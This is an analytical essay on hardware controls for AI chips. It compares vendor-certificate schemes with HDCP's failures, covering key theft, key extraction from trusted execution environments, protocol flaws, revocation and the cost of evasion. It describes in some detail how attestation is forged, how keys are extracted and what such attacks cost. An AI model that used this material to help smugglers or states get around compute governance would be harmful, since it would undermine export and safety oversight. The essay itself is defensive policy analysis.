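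HDCP's designers chose addition to save circuitry, but that reason mostly no longer applies. The 9,000-gate signature check in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* would just fit HDCP's budget of 10,000 gates, but a device also has to generate random numbers, agree on a session key, encrypt its messages and keep track of where it is in the handshake. Crosby and colleagues estimated that a secure HDCP would need about 30,000 gates, including 18,000 for RSA. Replacing the RSA circuit with the newer one would bring the total to roughly 21,000, still twice the budget. But even 30,000 gates are only about 120,000 transistors, and an H100 has 80 billion, so the maker of an accelerator has no good reason to repeat HDCP's shortcut.

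The keys also have to be independent in practice. A factory could give every controller its own certificate and still compute all the private keys from one secret seed, or keep copies of them in a database. A thief who took the seed or the database would have every controller's private key. Bellemare (2024), in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, writes that users of a processor's protected areas must assume that nobody learned the chip's root secret during manufacture, and that the manufacturer does not know the key the chip uses to sign its attestations. A buyer can hardly check either assumption. Nvidia fuses keys into its GPUs at the factory, so its customers have to trust that no copies survive.

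A chip can instead create its own secret, as the Secure Enclave in Apple's phones does with a random-number generator. Bellemare prefers a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit whose output depends on tiny variations between otherwise identical chips, which the manufacturer cannot predict or copy. With a PUF, the chip also does not have to store the secret in fuses, where somebody with the right microscope might read it.

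A secret that all devices share can bring the class break back, even if each device also has its own key. HDCP 2's global constant is one such secret, and the Secret Network, a blockchain for confidential contracts, had a more damaging one. Its servers relied on Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which run a program in an *enclave*, an area of memory that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The processors had attestation keys to prove that they were genuine, but every server's enclave held a copy of the same seed. Breaking HDCP 1 had required forty devices, but van Schaik, Seto and colleagues showed in *SGX.Fail* that one server was enough to break the whole Secret Network, which had a market value of about $150 million at the time. They registered the server with the network, extracted the seed and could then decrypt the internal state of every contract.

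Vendor certificates would also leave a mathematical route to the root key, at least in principle. Every accelerator contains the root's public key, and if the vendor used today's common signature methods, a large enough quantum computer could calculate the private key from it. This would be a class break as complete as the one in 2010, without anyone having to open a chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests using several signature methods, some resistant to quantum computers, along with some switches that use no cryptography.

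### Theft of a signing key

Devices on sale contained enough information to compute HDCP's master key, so nobody had to steal it from the licensing body. With certificates, the most obvious route to a class break would be to steal the vendor's root key. A thief could then certify any number of counterfeit controllers that accelerators would accept.

A leaked root signing key would do less damage than HDCP's leak in one respect, because it would not give its holder the private keys of genuine devices. But this would hardly help a government trying to limit what the chips do, because an evader does not need to impersonate a genuine controller if he can make his own.

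A thief might not need the root key. The vendor might give an intermediate key to a factory, or to another company that makes controllers, and that key could also certify counterfeits until somebody revoked it. The key that signs the accelerator's firmware would be just as useful, because the thief could sign a version that omits the controller check.

Companies have lost keys of these kinds several times. In March 2023 hackers stole data from MSI, a Taiwanese computer maker, and began to publish it when they got no ransom. According to Help Net Security's *MSI’s firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked*, the data included private keys for signing the firmware of 57 MSI products and Intel Boot Guard keys for 116. With Boot Guard, an Intel processor uses a key chosen by the PC's maker to check the first firmware the PC loads. Binarly (2023), the security company that analysed the data,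 put the Boot Guard figure at 166 two months later. Experts quoted in Dark Reading's *Leak of Intel Boot Guard Keys Could Have Security Repercussions for Years* thought the leak would leave devices vulnerable for a long time.

The laptop maker Clevo seems to have released its Boot Guard private keys itself. A talk at a conference of the UEFI Forum (2025), which maintains the PC firmware standard, described a 400-megabyte firmware update package that contained the keys along with user manuals and internal tools.

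In the PKfail case, manufacturers shipped products with keys that nobody should have trusted. On a PC, a *platform key* controls which software Secure Boot accepts. Binarly found that firmware suppliers had generated platform keys and shared them among several manufacturers, many of which never replaced them. One supplier, AMI, had meant its keys only for testing and had labelled them "DO NOT SHIP" or "DO NOT TRUST". Security Boulevard's *PKfail* (2024) puts the number of affected products at 813, with HP and Lenovo among the brands. Binarly later found more, and TechSpot reported that they included voting machines, medical devices and cash machines. The most widely used test key had leaked on GitHub in 2022.

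Nvidia has lost signing keys too. In 2022 the extortion group Lapsus$ stole two of its code-signing certificates and their private keys, and criminals used them to make malware look like Nvidia software. These keys were for Windows programs and drivers, so they would not have let anyone change a GPU's firmware. The theft is still relevant because Nvidia's root key would probably matter most in an AI chip scheme.

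The leaked Boot Guard and platform keys belonged mostly to PC makers and their firmware suppliers, and none was an Intel-wide root key. But Binarly also found a leaked private key that appears to sign Intel's own firmware for a small sensor processor, so chip companies can leak keys too. These cases cannot show how often keys leak, because companies that kept theirs safe did not make the news. But they suggest that a scheme becomes more vulnerable as more companies hold keys that can approve something. As an invented example, if twenty companies each had a 1% chance of leaking their key in any year, the chance of at least one leak within five years would be about 63%.

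A drawback of putting the controller outside the chip is that the makers of the server, the network card and the management processor might each want a key to certify their own products, which would leave more keys to steal. The accelerator's vendor could refuse and sign every controller's certificate itself, but every other manufacturer would then depend on it.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes several precautions for the key that authorises its chips. The authoriser could keep the key in a hardware security module, a device that signs messages without releasing the key. It could require several independent parties to cooperate on each signature, so that a thief would have to compromise more than one of them. It could also use different keys for different batches of chips, so that a stolen key would affect only one batch.

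HDCP could not have divided its devices into batches in this way, because any player had to work with any television. An accelerator only has to recognise the controllers that might be installed next to it, so a vendor could use a separate root for each product generation or even for each large customer. Using more roots means looking after more keys, and losing a key could be as bad as having it stolen. If an attacker destroyed every copy of an authorisation key, the chips that depend on it would stop working permanently. The authoriser therefore needs to keep backups in several places and guard each one.

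### Extraction of a genuine device's key

With certificates, a pirate who extracts one device's key can still clone that device, but the key does not help him compromise the rest of the system.

The most valuable key to extract in an AI chip scheme would be a controller's. A counterfeit with that key and a copy of the matching certificate could sign any firmware measurements the accelerator required. The counterfeit would unlock only one machine if each accelerator accepted a single controller, but if accelerators accepted any controller from the vendor, copies of the key could unlock all of them until the vendor revoked it. An accelerator needs only a public key to check a controller, so an attacker who opened the accelerator would find no secret that could be used to imitate a controller.

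Evidence from server and PC processors suggests that people with physical access often succeed in extracting keys. Van Schaik and colleagues surveyed the published attacks on SGX and found that on vulnerable machines an attacker could often recover attestation keys reliably within seconds. With such keys, their software could run protected programs outside any enclave on almost any hardware, including AMD and Apple chips, while passing as a genuine Intel processor.

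Van Schaik and colleagues also tested the copy protection in PowerDVD, the only software licensed to play ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs on PCs. PowerDVD used SGX to keep the discs' decryption keys from the PC's owner, but the researchers extracted keys that could fully decrypt a film. PowerDVD had made this easier by accepting machines that Intel's attestation service reported as out of date. Refusing them would have cut off many paying customers, few of whom would have known how to install the update. The maker of an AI accelerator could face similar pressure if a strict check threatened to stop a customer's data centre.

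Attacks have also succeeded against newer, fully updated machines. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report extracting attestation keys from current Intel server processors that Intel's own checks rated as fully trusted. They also took signing keys from a protected program on a current AMD processor. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had priced such a set-up at about $170,000. They also obtained the Secret Network's master key again, even though the network had strengthened its rules after the earlier attack.

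The attack undermined the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs, though Chuang and colleagues do not report extracting a key from one. In the cloud systems they tested, software on the server's main processor attested to the whole machine, including its GPU. Once they could forge the processor's attestation, they could present a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. They then ran jobs without any protection while the customer's checks passed. SecurityWeek described the same consequence for AI workloads. For a governance scheme, this means that a valid signature from a real GPU shows that the GPU exists somewhere, but may not show that it is the one running the job.

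Intel (2025) repeated that its product is not meant to resist physical attacks of this type, and AMD gave the same reason for planning no mitigation in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). This position is defensible for a cloud service whose operator guards the building. Intel advises anyone who relies on attestation to find out how well the machines are physically protected, and suggests that operators identify their own machines by certificate. Some of the affected services have begun to check where a machine is, or to accept only particular processors in places they trust. An inspector could do the same at a declared data centre, but nobody could stop smugglers from physically attacking a chip in their possession.

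Apple's Secure Enclave, a separate processor inside the iPhone's main chip that protects the phone's keys, is an encouraging example. It too is physically accessible to whoever has the phone. Rohlf (2024), in an essay on hardware controls for AI, wrote that it "has largely held up to various attacks in recent years", although Bellemare notes that researchers have attacked smartphone enclaves despite their physical defences. This record suggests that a small component designed from the start to resist its owner can withstand attacks much better than a large server processor that was not.

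Rohlf doubted that the example would carry over to AI chips. Getting around an export control is worth much more than breaking into a phone, so he expected a state to invest far more in it. He also argued that the most important factor is how the cost of an attack grows with the number of chips. An attacker only has to pay once to find a software flaw that opens every chip, but if he has to extract a different key from each chip with special equipment, ten thousand chips may cost him ten thousand times as much as one.

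Certificates help to make an attacker's total cost rise with the number of controllers attacked, but they do not guarantee that each extraction is expensive. The $1,000 of equipment in *TEE.fail* is reusable, so the cost per machine would be mostly labour. Van Schaik and colleagues estimated that $36 million would be enough to compromise about 720,000 machines running SGX, or $50 each. At that price, extracting the keys from all the controllers in an AI cluster would add little to the price of the accelerators. However, the estimate is for a different product with known flaws, and a well-designed controller could be much harder to open.

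A scheme can survive some successful extractions if somebody notices them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that treaties should aim for hardware that shows signs of tampering, like nuclear inspectors' seals, rather than hardware that nobody can break. Each controller should also have a recognisable identity. SGX's original attestation deliberately hid which processor had signed a message to protect the owner's privacy, which makes a stolen key harder to trace. If controllers sign with individual keys and report to somebody, two machines using the same key at once would reveal the clone. Controllers that never connect to a network would not provide this warning.

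### Errors in the handshake

HDCP 2 had certificates, but Green still found a way for an impostor to recover a player's secret from a version 2.1 television. An AI chip scheme could have similar mistakes even if it used an established protocol, most likely SPDM, the standard for authentication between computer components.

SPDM has considerable industry support. Cremers, Dax and Naska, in *Formal Analysis of SPDM*, list AMD, Google, Intel and Nvidia among the members of DMTF, the body that publishes it, and note that it borrows ideas from TLS 1.3, the current protocol for secure websites. They built a mathematical model of version 1.2 in which an attacker can read, block and alter every message, then used a tool to search for either a successful attack or a proof that there is none. They first examined SPDM's modes separately, and found a serious flaw when they later modelled them together.

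The flaw involved two ways for devices to start a protected session. They can agree on a new key through a Diffie-Hellman exchange and prove their identities with certificates, or they can rely on a secret they already share. If a device supported both methods, an attacker could exploit the interaction between them to open a session without proving an identity. NVD's *CVE-2023-31127 Detail*, the US government's entry on the flaw, describes it as a bypass of mutual authentication in *libspdm*, DMTF's sample software. HDCP 2.1's distance test had failed in much the same way, because an attacker could mix two versions of the test that were each secure on their own.

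The flaw affected only devices that answered SPDM requests and required mutual authentication. So if an accelerator waited for its controller to start the exchange, an attacker might have been able to pose as the controller. An accelerator that started the exchange itself and checked the controller's answers would not have been exposed to this flaw. A designer who writes only that two components "authenticate each other" can easily overlook this difference.

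DMTF corrected the software in version 2.3.2, according to OSV's *CVE-2023-31127*, an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software. The entry lists versions 1.0 to 2.3 as affected and states that the SPDM specification does not contain the vulnerability. Cremers and colleagues dispute this, and their fix has since gone into both the specification and the sample software. The disagreement matters because a chip company that writes its own software from the specification would avoid a mistake in DMTF's sample code but could reproduce one in the specification.

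The researchers then proved that their model of the corrected protocol was free of such attacks. HDCP's designers are not known to have published a comparable proof. The researchers' proof assumes that private keys stay private and that the software follows the specification, so it does not cover a machine whose attestation key an attacker has already extracted.

The off-switch proposal also recommends formal proofs, designs small enough for outsiders to audit, and several independently designed kinds of switch on each chip. An attacker has to defeat nearly all the switches to use the chip, so each new kind makes the attack harder. Supporting several ways to authenticate, which caused the trouble in SPDM, makes an attack easier because only one of them has to fail. An accelerator should therefore support a single way to authenticate its controller, even if the standard offers more.

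### A genuine controller with the wrong rule

A certificate shows which component is present. It does not show that the component enforces the intended rule.

A player could check that a television or converter had licensed keys, but HDCP similarly relied on the licence agreement to ensure that the product then handled the film properly. HDCP 2's converters, for example, were licensed products that would still pass a film to a counterfeit HDCP 1 receiver.

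Attestation helps a little, since the accelerator can refuse firmware that is not on its list. But a measurement only identifies the firmware and can't establish that it is correct. If the approved version has a bug, every controller running it will have the same bug, along with a valid certificate and the expected measurement.

The rule itself may be hard to enforce, for example if a controller has to permit ordinary computing but stop the unauthorised training of AI models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software has recognised training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, using signals such as power and network traffic. The operators in those tests cooperated, and nobody has systematically tested what happens when an operator tries to disguise the work.

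Even with honest operators, a controller would raise false alarms. In a data centre with 1,000 jobs, of which 50 are training runs, a controller that classifies 95% of each type correctly would flag about 48 of the training runs and about 48 of the other 950 jobs, so half its alarms would be false. Power consumption alone is a weaker guide. According to the same survey, it cannot distinguish training from work such as climate simulation or financial modelling, and no published study has measured how often relying on it would cause false alarms.

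A controller also has to be able to enforce its rule. The off-switch proposal asks auditors to inspect the chip's layout and confirm that every route for computation or data passes through several switches. In the guarantee-processor design, one component would make all the decisions, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls a single point of failure. According to the survey, the H100's existing activity counters are the weakest option against a determined owner, because engineers designed them for debugging. Signing the counters' readings would prove where they came from but not make them more reliable.

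Vendor certificates would not remove the need to trust the vendor. Bellemare points out that users of commercial chips have to trust both that the design is secure and that the factory followed it. Nvidia's signature on a controller may satisfy an American regulator, but a Chinese buyer might worry that the controller could spy on its work or shut it down in a crisis, which the signature would not rule out. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests auditing the final design, then taking apart a random sample of finished chips and comparing them with that design. Such audits would have to establish what the controller does. The certificate could then show that a particular device is of the audited type.

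### The failures compared

| Failure | HDCP case | Effect of vendor certificates | Evidence from other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing the master key from device keys | About forty devices' keys were enough in HDCP 1 | Remove it, if the keys are independent and devices share no secret | One server exposed the Secret Network's shared seed (van Schaik and colleagues) |
| Theft of a signing key | No known theft; HDCP 2's root key would be the target | Do not remove it; theft becomes the obvious route to a class break | MSI lost Boot Guard keys for 116 products (Help Net Security) or 166 (Binarly); PKfail affected at least 813 (Security Boulevard) |
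| Extraction of one device's key | Let a pirate clone the device and supplied part of the master key | Limit the damage to one identity | Equipment under $1,000 was enough for server processors (Chuang and colleagues); Apple's Secure Enclave has largely held up (Rohlf) |
| Error in the handshake | Pairing and distance test in HDCP 2.1 | Do not remove it | Bypass of mutual authentication in SPDM's sample software, since fixed (NVD) |
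| Genuine device that fails to enforce the rule | Licensed converters could pass films to counterfeit HDCP 1 receivers | Do not remove it | Nobody has systematically tested training detectors against evasion (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*) |

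## Could a compromised key be replaced in chips already sold?

A vendor can replace a compromised key in a chip it has already sold if the chip stores the key where a signed message can change it and the message reaches the chip. Delivering the message is often the harder part, because the accelerator's owner controls what reaches it and may be the one using the stolen key. The repair also depends on which key leaked. The table is an inference from how certificate chains work, and Petrie's 2024 and 2025 designs cover parts of it.

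| What leaked | What the accelerator must store | Message it must receive | If the message never arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| One controller's private key | A numbered list of revoked controllers | A newer list with the vendor's signature | It keeps accepting copies of that controller |
| A signing key below the root | The root's public key and a numbered list of revoked signing keys | A newer list, signed with the root key | It keeps accepting every controller that the stolen key certifies |
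| The root key | A second root public key and a way to retire the first | An order to retire the first root, signed with the second root's private key | It keeps accepting any controller the thief makes |

### Revoking a controller or a signing key

Revocation should work better against a cloned controller than it did against forged HDCP 1 devices, because an attacker cannot compute a new identity when the vendor bans the old one. But HDCP's revocation lists were easier to deliver, since they came with new films and a pirate who wanted the films received the lists too. An accelerator can keep computing without anything new from outside, so an owner with a cloned controller can leave the latest list uninstalled. A network connection makes little difference, because an uncooperative owner can block the list at the firewall, while a cooperative one can carry it into an isolated data centre on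 a storage device.

If a thief steals a factory's signing key, the vendor can use the root key to revoke it. But accelerators would then also reject the factory's genuine controllers, because their certificates were signed with the same key. The vendor does not have to replace these controllers. Their own private keys are still secret, so the vendor can sign their public keys again with a new signing key and send out the new certificates. It needs a reliable record of which public keys belong to genuine controllers, or it might certify the thief's counterfeits. Petrie assumes in his 2024 design that the manufacturer keeps such a record for its chips. An accelerator will lock if it receives the revocation before its controller has a new certificate, so the vendor has to deliver the certificate first.

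The regulator's key in the 2024 design is easier to replace than a root, because the manufacturer can sign new firmware that contains a different key. Lawful owners' saved licences would then stop working, and the regulator would have to issue replacements in time.

### Read-only memory, spare keys and fuses

The factory prints a chip's read-only memory into the silicon, so no message can change it later. Storing the root public key there protects it from attackers but also stops the vendor from replacing it. Petrie's 2025 design, described in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, wires the authoriser's public key into the circuits, partly because a key added after manufacture could be the wrong one, by accident or on purpose. The design includes no procedure for replacing the key. If the private key leaks, anyone who has it can issue licences that the chips will accept for as long as the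 chips work.

A vendor could prepare for a leak by building several root public keys into each chip and using only the first. The chip would also have *fuses*, tiny elements that it can permanently change once. On receiving a valid order, it would blow the fuse that retires the first root key and start using the second. Neither of Petrie's designs describes such spare keys, although the 2025 design allows for more than one wired-in key. The H100 product brief that Petrie quotes lists "key revocation" among the functions of the component that checks the GPU's firmware. The quoted passage does not specify which keys can be revoked or whether the chip has replacements.

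The order to retire the first root key should require the second root key's signature. If the first key could retire the spares, anyone who stole it could do so immediately and leave the vendor with no way to recover. The vendor should also store the spare private keys in a different place from the first, so that a single theft cannot take them all.

Adding a spare root key to a chip already sold would be hard. A fingerprint of a public key typically takes 256 bits, which may be more than the chip's spare fuse memory can hold. Retiring a key already in the chip takes only one bit, but the owner might try to stop the chip from writing that bit. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* warns that writing to antifuses, a similar kind of one-way memory, depends on an external high-voltage source that somebody might disable. The accelerator should therefore confirm that the fuse has changed before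 it resumes work.

### Why old firmware has to stop working

Suppose version 7 of an accelerator's firmware contains the stolen regulator key and version 8 contains the new one. The manufacturer's signature on version 7 is still valid, so an owner could reinstall it and use forged licences again. Rollback protection prevents this by recording the lowest version the chip may run. Petrie calls this record a ratchet because the number can only increase.

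The new firmware does not help if the owner can install it without moving the ratchet to 8. A chip that never receives version 8 can also keep running version 7 indefinitely. Attestation of the ratchet's position would reveal that a cloud company had overlooked some of its machines, but it would help less against an owner who claims that the missing chips were lost in transit. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) raises that possibility. Revocation lists also need a ratchet, because otherwise an owner could reload an old list.

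### Expiry as a means of delivery

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* points out that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to shielded chips in an unknown place with no internet connection. Both of Petrie's designs therefore make the chip stop by itself when its allowance runs out. Petrie and Aarne add that each licence could state the oldest firmware version allowed. This would help with replacing keys, because an owner who wanted to keep using the chip would have to install the new firmware and the new keys with it. The licence would then deliver key changes much as new films delivered HDCP's revocation lists.

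For isolated data centres, Petrie and Aarne suggest a *data diode*, which lets data in but not out. An owner can ignore a key change until the next licence is due, so if chips need a new licence every three months, a stolen key could stay in use for up to three months after the vendor has replaced it. Shorter intervals reduce this delay but give operators more work and more chances to miss a renewal.

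Owners could also stockpile licences. The example licence in the 2024 design runs a chip for just under a week and has no expiry date, so about 54 saved licences would keep a chip running for a year after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests regulators could demand proof that an owner has used old licences before granting more. The 2025 design largely avoids the problem because each licence works only for a fresh random number.

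### Protecting the keys in advance

A vendor can keep its root key on a machine with no network connection and use it only occasionally, to certify the signing keys below it. This protects the root key from hackers who break into the company's network, but not from a dishonest employee with access to the machine. Keeping the key offline also slows an emergency revocation, because the authorised people have to gather wherever the key is.

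The key that signs short-lived licences cannot stay offline in this way. In a calculation about random numbers, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* assumes a million chips with a thousand security blocks each, and two licences per block per day. That comes to two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. Shorter licences limit the harm from a missed update, but the authoriser must use its private key more often, on systems that are harder to isolate.

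Using a separate root for each product generation limits how many chips a theft affects, but the newest root would still be a very valuable target. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that the computing power of all installed Nvidia chips was doubling every ten months. At that rate, chips from the latest year would provide more than half the total. Separate roots also make repairs less flexible, since a spare controller for one generation would not unlock accelerators from another.

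Another precaution is to require several regulators to sign each licence. Petrie suggests the requirement could be a fraction of the approved regulators, such as two-thirds. As an invented example, suppose each regulator's key has a 5% chance of being stolen over some period, and a separate 5% chance that its holder loses it or refuses to sign. If these events are independent, the risks are as follows.

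| Signatures required | Chance that thieves can issue licences | Chance that regulators cannot |
|---|---|---|
| One regulator's only key | 5% | 5% |
| Any one of three | 14.3% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.01% | 14.3% |

Requiring two of three keys is safer in both respects than relying on one. The assumption of independence is optimistic, though, because the same attacker may target all three regulators, and governments may refuse to sign for the same political reason. Aarne and Petrie describe a government that secretly finds a way around the controls on its own chips and then refuses to sign updates for other countries' chips. They propose requiring all the approving governments to sign a new set of rules, but letting a majority extend the current rules if the governments cannot agree. With three governments, two could still threaten to withhold an extension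 from the third.

Extensions can also keep a stolen key in use. If one signature were enough to extend the old firmware, a government could publicly approve the replacement and secretly extend the old version for its own data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each government's signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs and will not sign conflicting versions, but they leave the details to further research.

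Splitting the authority to sign also makes recovery easier. Petrie and Aarne would let an update change who may approve later updates, so if three governments each held a key and one key leaked, the other two governments could replace it. But a thief with two keys could remove the third government in the same way. Requiring all three signatures to change the list of approved keys would prevent this. The governments could usually still replace a copied key, because its owner could still sign with it. But if one government lost its key completely, nobody could change the list again.

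None of this helps if only the manufacturer can sign the firmware, since a thief with its signing key could remove the licence check. Petrie notes that an attacker could also get an employee to put a back door in an official release.

### After a root key has leaked

Suppose a vendor learns that someone has copied its root key. Accelerators that still accept the key will also accept any controller the thief makes. Rejecting the key would block those controllers, but it would also stop the accelerators from working for lawful owners unless their controllers already have certificates from a new root.

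If the chips have a spare root, the vendor can replace the old one in stages. It first sets accelerators to accept both roots, then gives genuine controllers new certificates, and finally retires the old root. Counterfeit controllers work until the old root is retired. A short overlap would leave some lawful owners with idle machines, but a longer one would give the thief's customers more time to use the counterfeits. HDCP's overlap has lasted for years because people kept their old televisions.

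Even a well-timed replacement would not stop someone with a counterfeit controller, because he has no reason to install the update that retires the old root. Expiry might not stop him either. If the controller renews the accelerator's allowance, a counterfeit can renew it indefinitely, and the deadline will stop only lawful owners who missed the update. The renewal would have to come from somebody whose key the thief does not have, such as a regulator. The vendor should also use separate roots for controllers and firmware, so that the thief cannot use the stolen root to authorise firmware that removes the check.

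If the chips have only one wired-in key, as the 2025 design permits, the authoriser has no good option once the private key leaks. If it stopped issuing licences, only the lawful owners' chips would halt, while those of the thief's customers would keep running. The authoriser would probably do better to keep issuing licences and treat the off-switch as lost on all of those chips.

The design's mix of security blocks offers a partial defence. If a different organisation held the key for each kind of block, a thief with one key could not unlock the whole chip. But lawful owners' chips would keep working only if every organisation kept issuing licences.

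A chip could slow down instead of halting when its authorisation fails. Petrie and Aarne discuss a minimal version of the rules that partly throttles the accelerator and that nobody can revoke. Lawful owners would then keep some service if a key change went wrong. However, nobody could repair a security flaw in that version without the owner's cooperation, and evaders might accept mild throttling.

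### Microsoft's replacement of its 2011 certificates

Microsoft has recently carried out a large key change for PCs. Secure Boot uses a hierarchy of keys, with the PC maker's platform key at the top. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025) explains that all Windows devices had carried the same Microsoft certificates below that level since Windows introduced Secure Boot. The certificates dated from 2011 and expired on 24 June, 27 June and 19 October 2026. Microsoft was therefore replacing keys below the root, on a schedule it had known for years, and not in response to a theft.

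About three years still passed between the new certificates of 2023 and the first expiry. Microsoft began sending out the new certificates through monthly updates in October 2025, according to its *Secure Boot certificate deployment guide and tools*. Cybersecurity Dive put the number of devices at more than a billion. Microsoft engineers said all Windows 11 devices made since 2024 had either come with the new certificates or already received them, Kundu reported in *Windows Secure Boot certificates set to expire in June*.

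The change did not go smoothly everywhere. Windows Latest's *Microsoft confirms Secure Boot update failing on some Windows 11 PCs* (2026) reported in July, after the first certificates had expired, that Microsoft had paused the update on some PCs with known problems because they needed new firmware that was not yet available. Some HP computers had got stuck at the screen for BitLocker, Windows' disk encryption. The Bulgarian news report *Windows преминава към нова версия на Secure Boot* warned that a PC with the new start-up software would fail to boot properly if its owner returned to the old certificates.

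Older machines often got no new certificates. Dell provided none for devices whose service life ended before 2026, and HP's new firmware excluded PCs from 2018 and earlier, according to Kundu's *Microsoft's Windows Secure Boot certificates just expired*. Data centres had more work than home users, since Microsoft's *Windows Server Secure Boot playbook for certificates expiring in 2026* told administrators to update by hand any servers that lacked the new certificates.

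Microsoft could tolerate these gaps because PCs with expired certificates still start. According to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026), they only stop receiving new protections for the start-up process, including revocations. Maruccia, in *Windows Secure Boot certificates are expiring after more than 15 years*, adds that newer software may eventually fail to load on them. An accelerator that kept working with an expired root would let its owner escape control, so a governance scheme would have to be stricter, leaving every machine that missed the change idle.

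An AI chip vendor would have some advantages over Microsoft, with far fewer chips to update, fewer models, and professionals running most of them. But it would have less time, because accelerators stay useful for frontier work for only a few years after a new generation arrives. A replacement that took three years would come too late for many of them. After a theft, the vendor would have to move much faster than Microsoft, with less testing, and any mistake could stop a data centre.

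Another Microsoft change suggests a way to limit such outages. Certificates that PCs use to verify the Windows Update servers will expire in May and June 2027, and devices without replacements will lose access to the service. *Windows PCs missing key updates could lose security fixes in 2027* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that supported devices can recover after the deadline if somebody installs the update by hand. A locked accelerator should also be able to load signed firmware and certificates from a storage device, so that a lawful owner who misses a deadline can restart it without returning it to the factory.

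## Would law and cost protect AI chips better than they protected video?

Cost should protect AI chips better than it protected video. Once a pirate had recorded a film, anyone could copy the file for almost nothing, but someone who defeats the controls on one accelerator still has to buy, house and power each additional one. Law may help less. Television makers obeyed it because they had American sales to lose, but those most likely to evade an AI chip scheme are smugglers, who are already breaking the law, and states, which courts may be unable to punish.

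The comparison with films is an inference from how the two goods work, and the prices in the examples below are invented.

### What an ungoverned cluster costs

At $30,000 each, 10,000 accelerators would cost $300 million. If each needed a kilowatt, including cooling, the cluster would draw 10 megawatts, and the electricity would cost about $8.8 million a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The site would also be hard to hide. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that infrared imaging can reveal undeclared data centres by their heat.

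Cost protects less well if the aim is to stop anyone from training one particular dangerous model. A trained model is a file that nobody can recall once it is published, so a single ungoverned cluster might be enough to defeat the controls, just as one recording was enough to spread a film. Cost protects better if the aim is to limit a rival's total computing power, because serving a model to millions of users takes many chips, as training does.

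People can also copy and share the means of defeating the controls, as they do with films. A stolen signing key is a short number that anyone could post online, as someone did with HDCP's master key in 2010.

### The first break and every one after it

The total cost of an attack on *N* chips is roughly

`F + cN`

where *F* is the cost of the first break and *c* is the extra cost for each chip. *F* might pay for researchers to find a flaw in the firmware, and *c* for a technician to open one controller and extract its key.

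Suppose the fixed cost of the attack, *F*, is $2 million for the invented cluster. If the flaw works on every chip at no extra cost, *c* is zero and the attack adds 0.7% to the price of the hardware. The $2 million is less than the cluster's electricity bill for three months. If each chip costs another $5,000 to unlock, the attack costs $52 million and adds 17%.

The table adds a design that is much harder to break the first time and gives the attack's cost as a share of the chips' price.

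| Design | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| *F* = $2 million, *c* = 0 | 6.7% | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| *F* = $2 million, *c* = $5,000 | 23% | 17% | 17% |
| *F* = $50 million, *c* = 0 | 167% | 17% | 1.7% |

At 10,000 chips, the design with a $50 million first break is about as expensive to defeat as the one that costs $2 million and then $5,000 per chip. At 100,000 chips, the first design costs about a tenth as much to defeat as the second. Whether a class break is possible therefore matters more than whether a chip can be broken at all. A scheme can survive attackers who unlock chips one at a time. But a very secure chip with one shared weakness protects least against the largest buyers, whom governments worry about most. The first attacker could also sell or publish the method, and everyone after him would pay almost nothing for *F*.

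Rohlf likewise wants attackers to have to pay again to break each chip. He also thinks a control has to be nearly perfect to be useful for long, since an adversary who has the hardware can refuse patches. That standard makes sense if the control is mostly firmware, because any serious bug in shared firmware exposes every chip that runs it. The standard is too strict for a design in which attackers must physically attack each chip separately.

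If accelerators accept any controller from the vendor, *c* is only the price of a counterfeit with a copied key. Pairing each accelerator with a single controller raises *c* to the cost of opening a controller, but even that may be cheap. Van Schaik and colleagues estimated $50 per machine for Intel's enclaves, and at that price the attack on the invented cluster would add only 0.8%.

Cost deters attacks on an off-die controller less than attacks on a control inside the accelerator. If the control is inside the accelerator, an attacker who ruins one chip in five would have to buy 12,500 to end up with 10,000 that work, at an extra cost of $75 million. An attacker who ruins an off-die controller loses a much cheaper part, although an accelerator paired with it would then need a new controller.

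Labour may deter attackers more than equipment does. If a skilled technician needed eight hours for each controller, 10,000 controllers would take 40 technicians about a year, and any of those technicians might reveal the work to others.

Attackers will also compare the cost of breaking the controls with the cost of avoiding them. Film pirates mostly ignored HDCP because copying a disc was easier. Rohlf warns that controls on some chips offer no protection if an adversary can get equally powerful chips that lack them, and he points to reports that China would start 18 semiconductor projects in 2024 alone. Overly strict export controls could also backfire by encouraging a rival to develop its own technology, as they do in a model by Yoon and colleagues cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

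### Smugglers and states

A video pirate could build a working HDCP device for a few hundred euros and had little reason to spend more. Chip smugglers handle far larger sums. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times investigation which found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months, or about 33,000 chips at $30,000 each. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000 that go straight into a data centre. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, the office of US senator Mike Rounds has said that reports identify at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with deals of more than $100 million each. A network of that size could fund a $2 million class break from a single deal.

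A state can spend even more, and may value the result for reasons other than profit. An extra 17% in cost would probably not stop a government that considers AI essential to its security, but it might deter a company that can rent chips lawfully.

A large cloud company has as much reason to obey the law as HDCP's licensees had, since it wants to buy next year's chips. A shell company in a third country has much less to lose. Grunewald says such companies import the chips lawfully, relabel them, ship them on to China and disappear.

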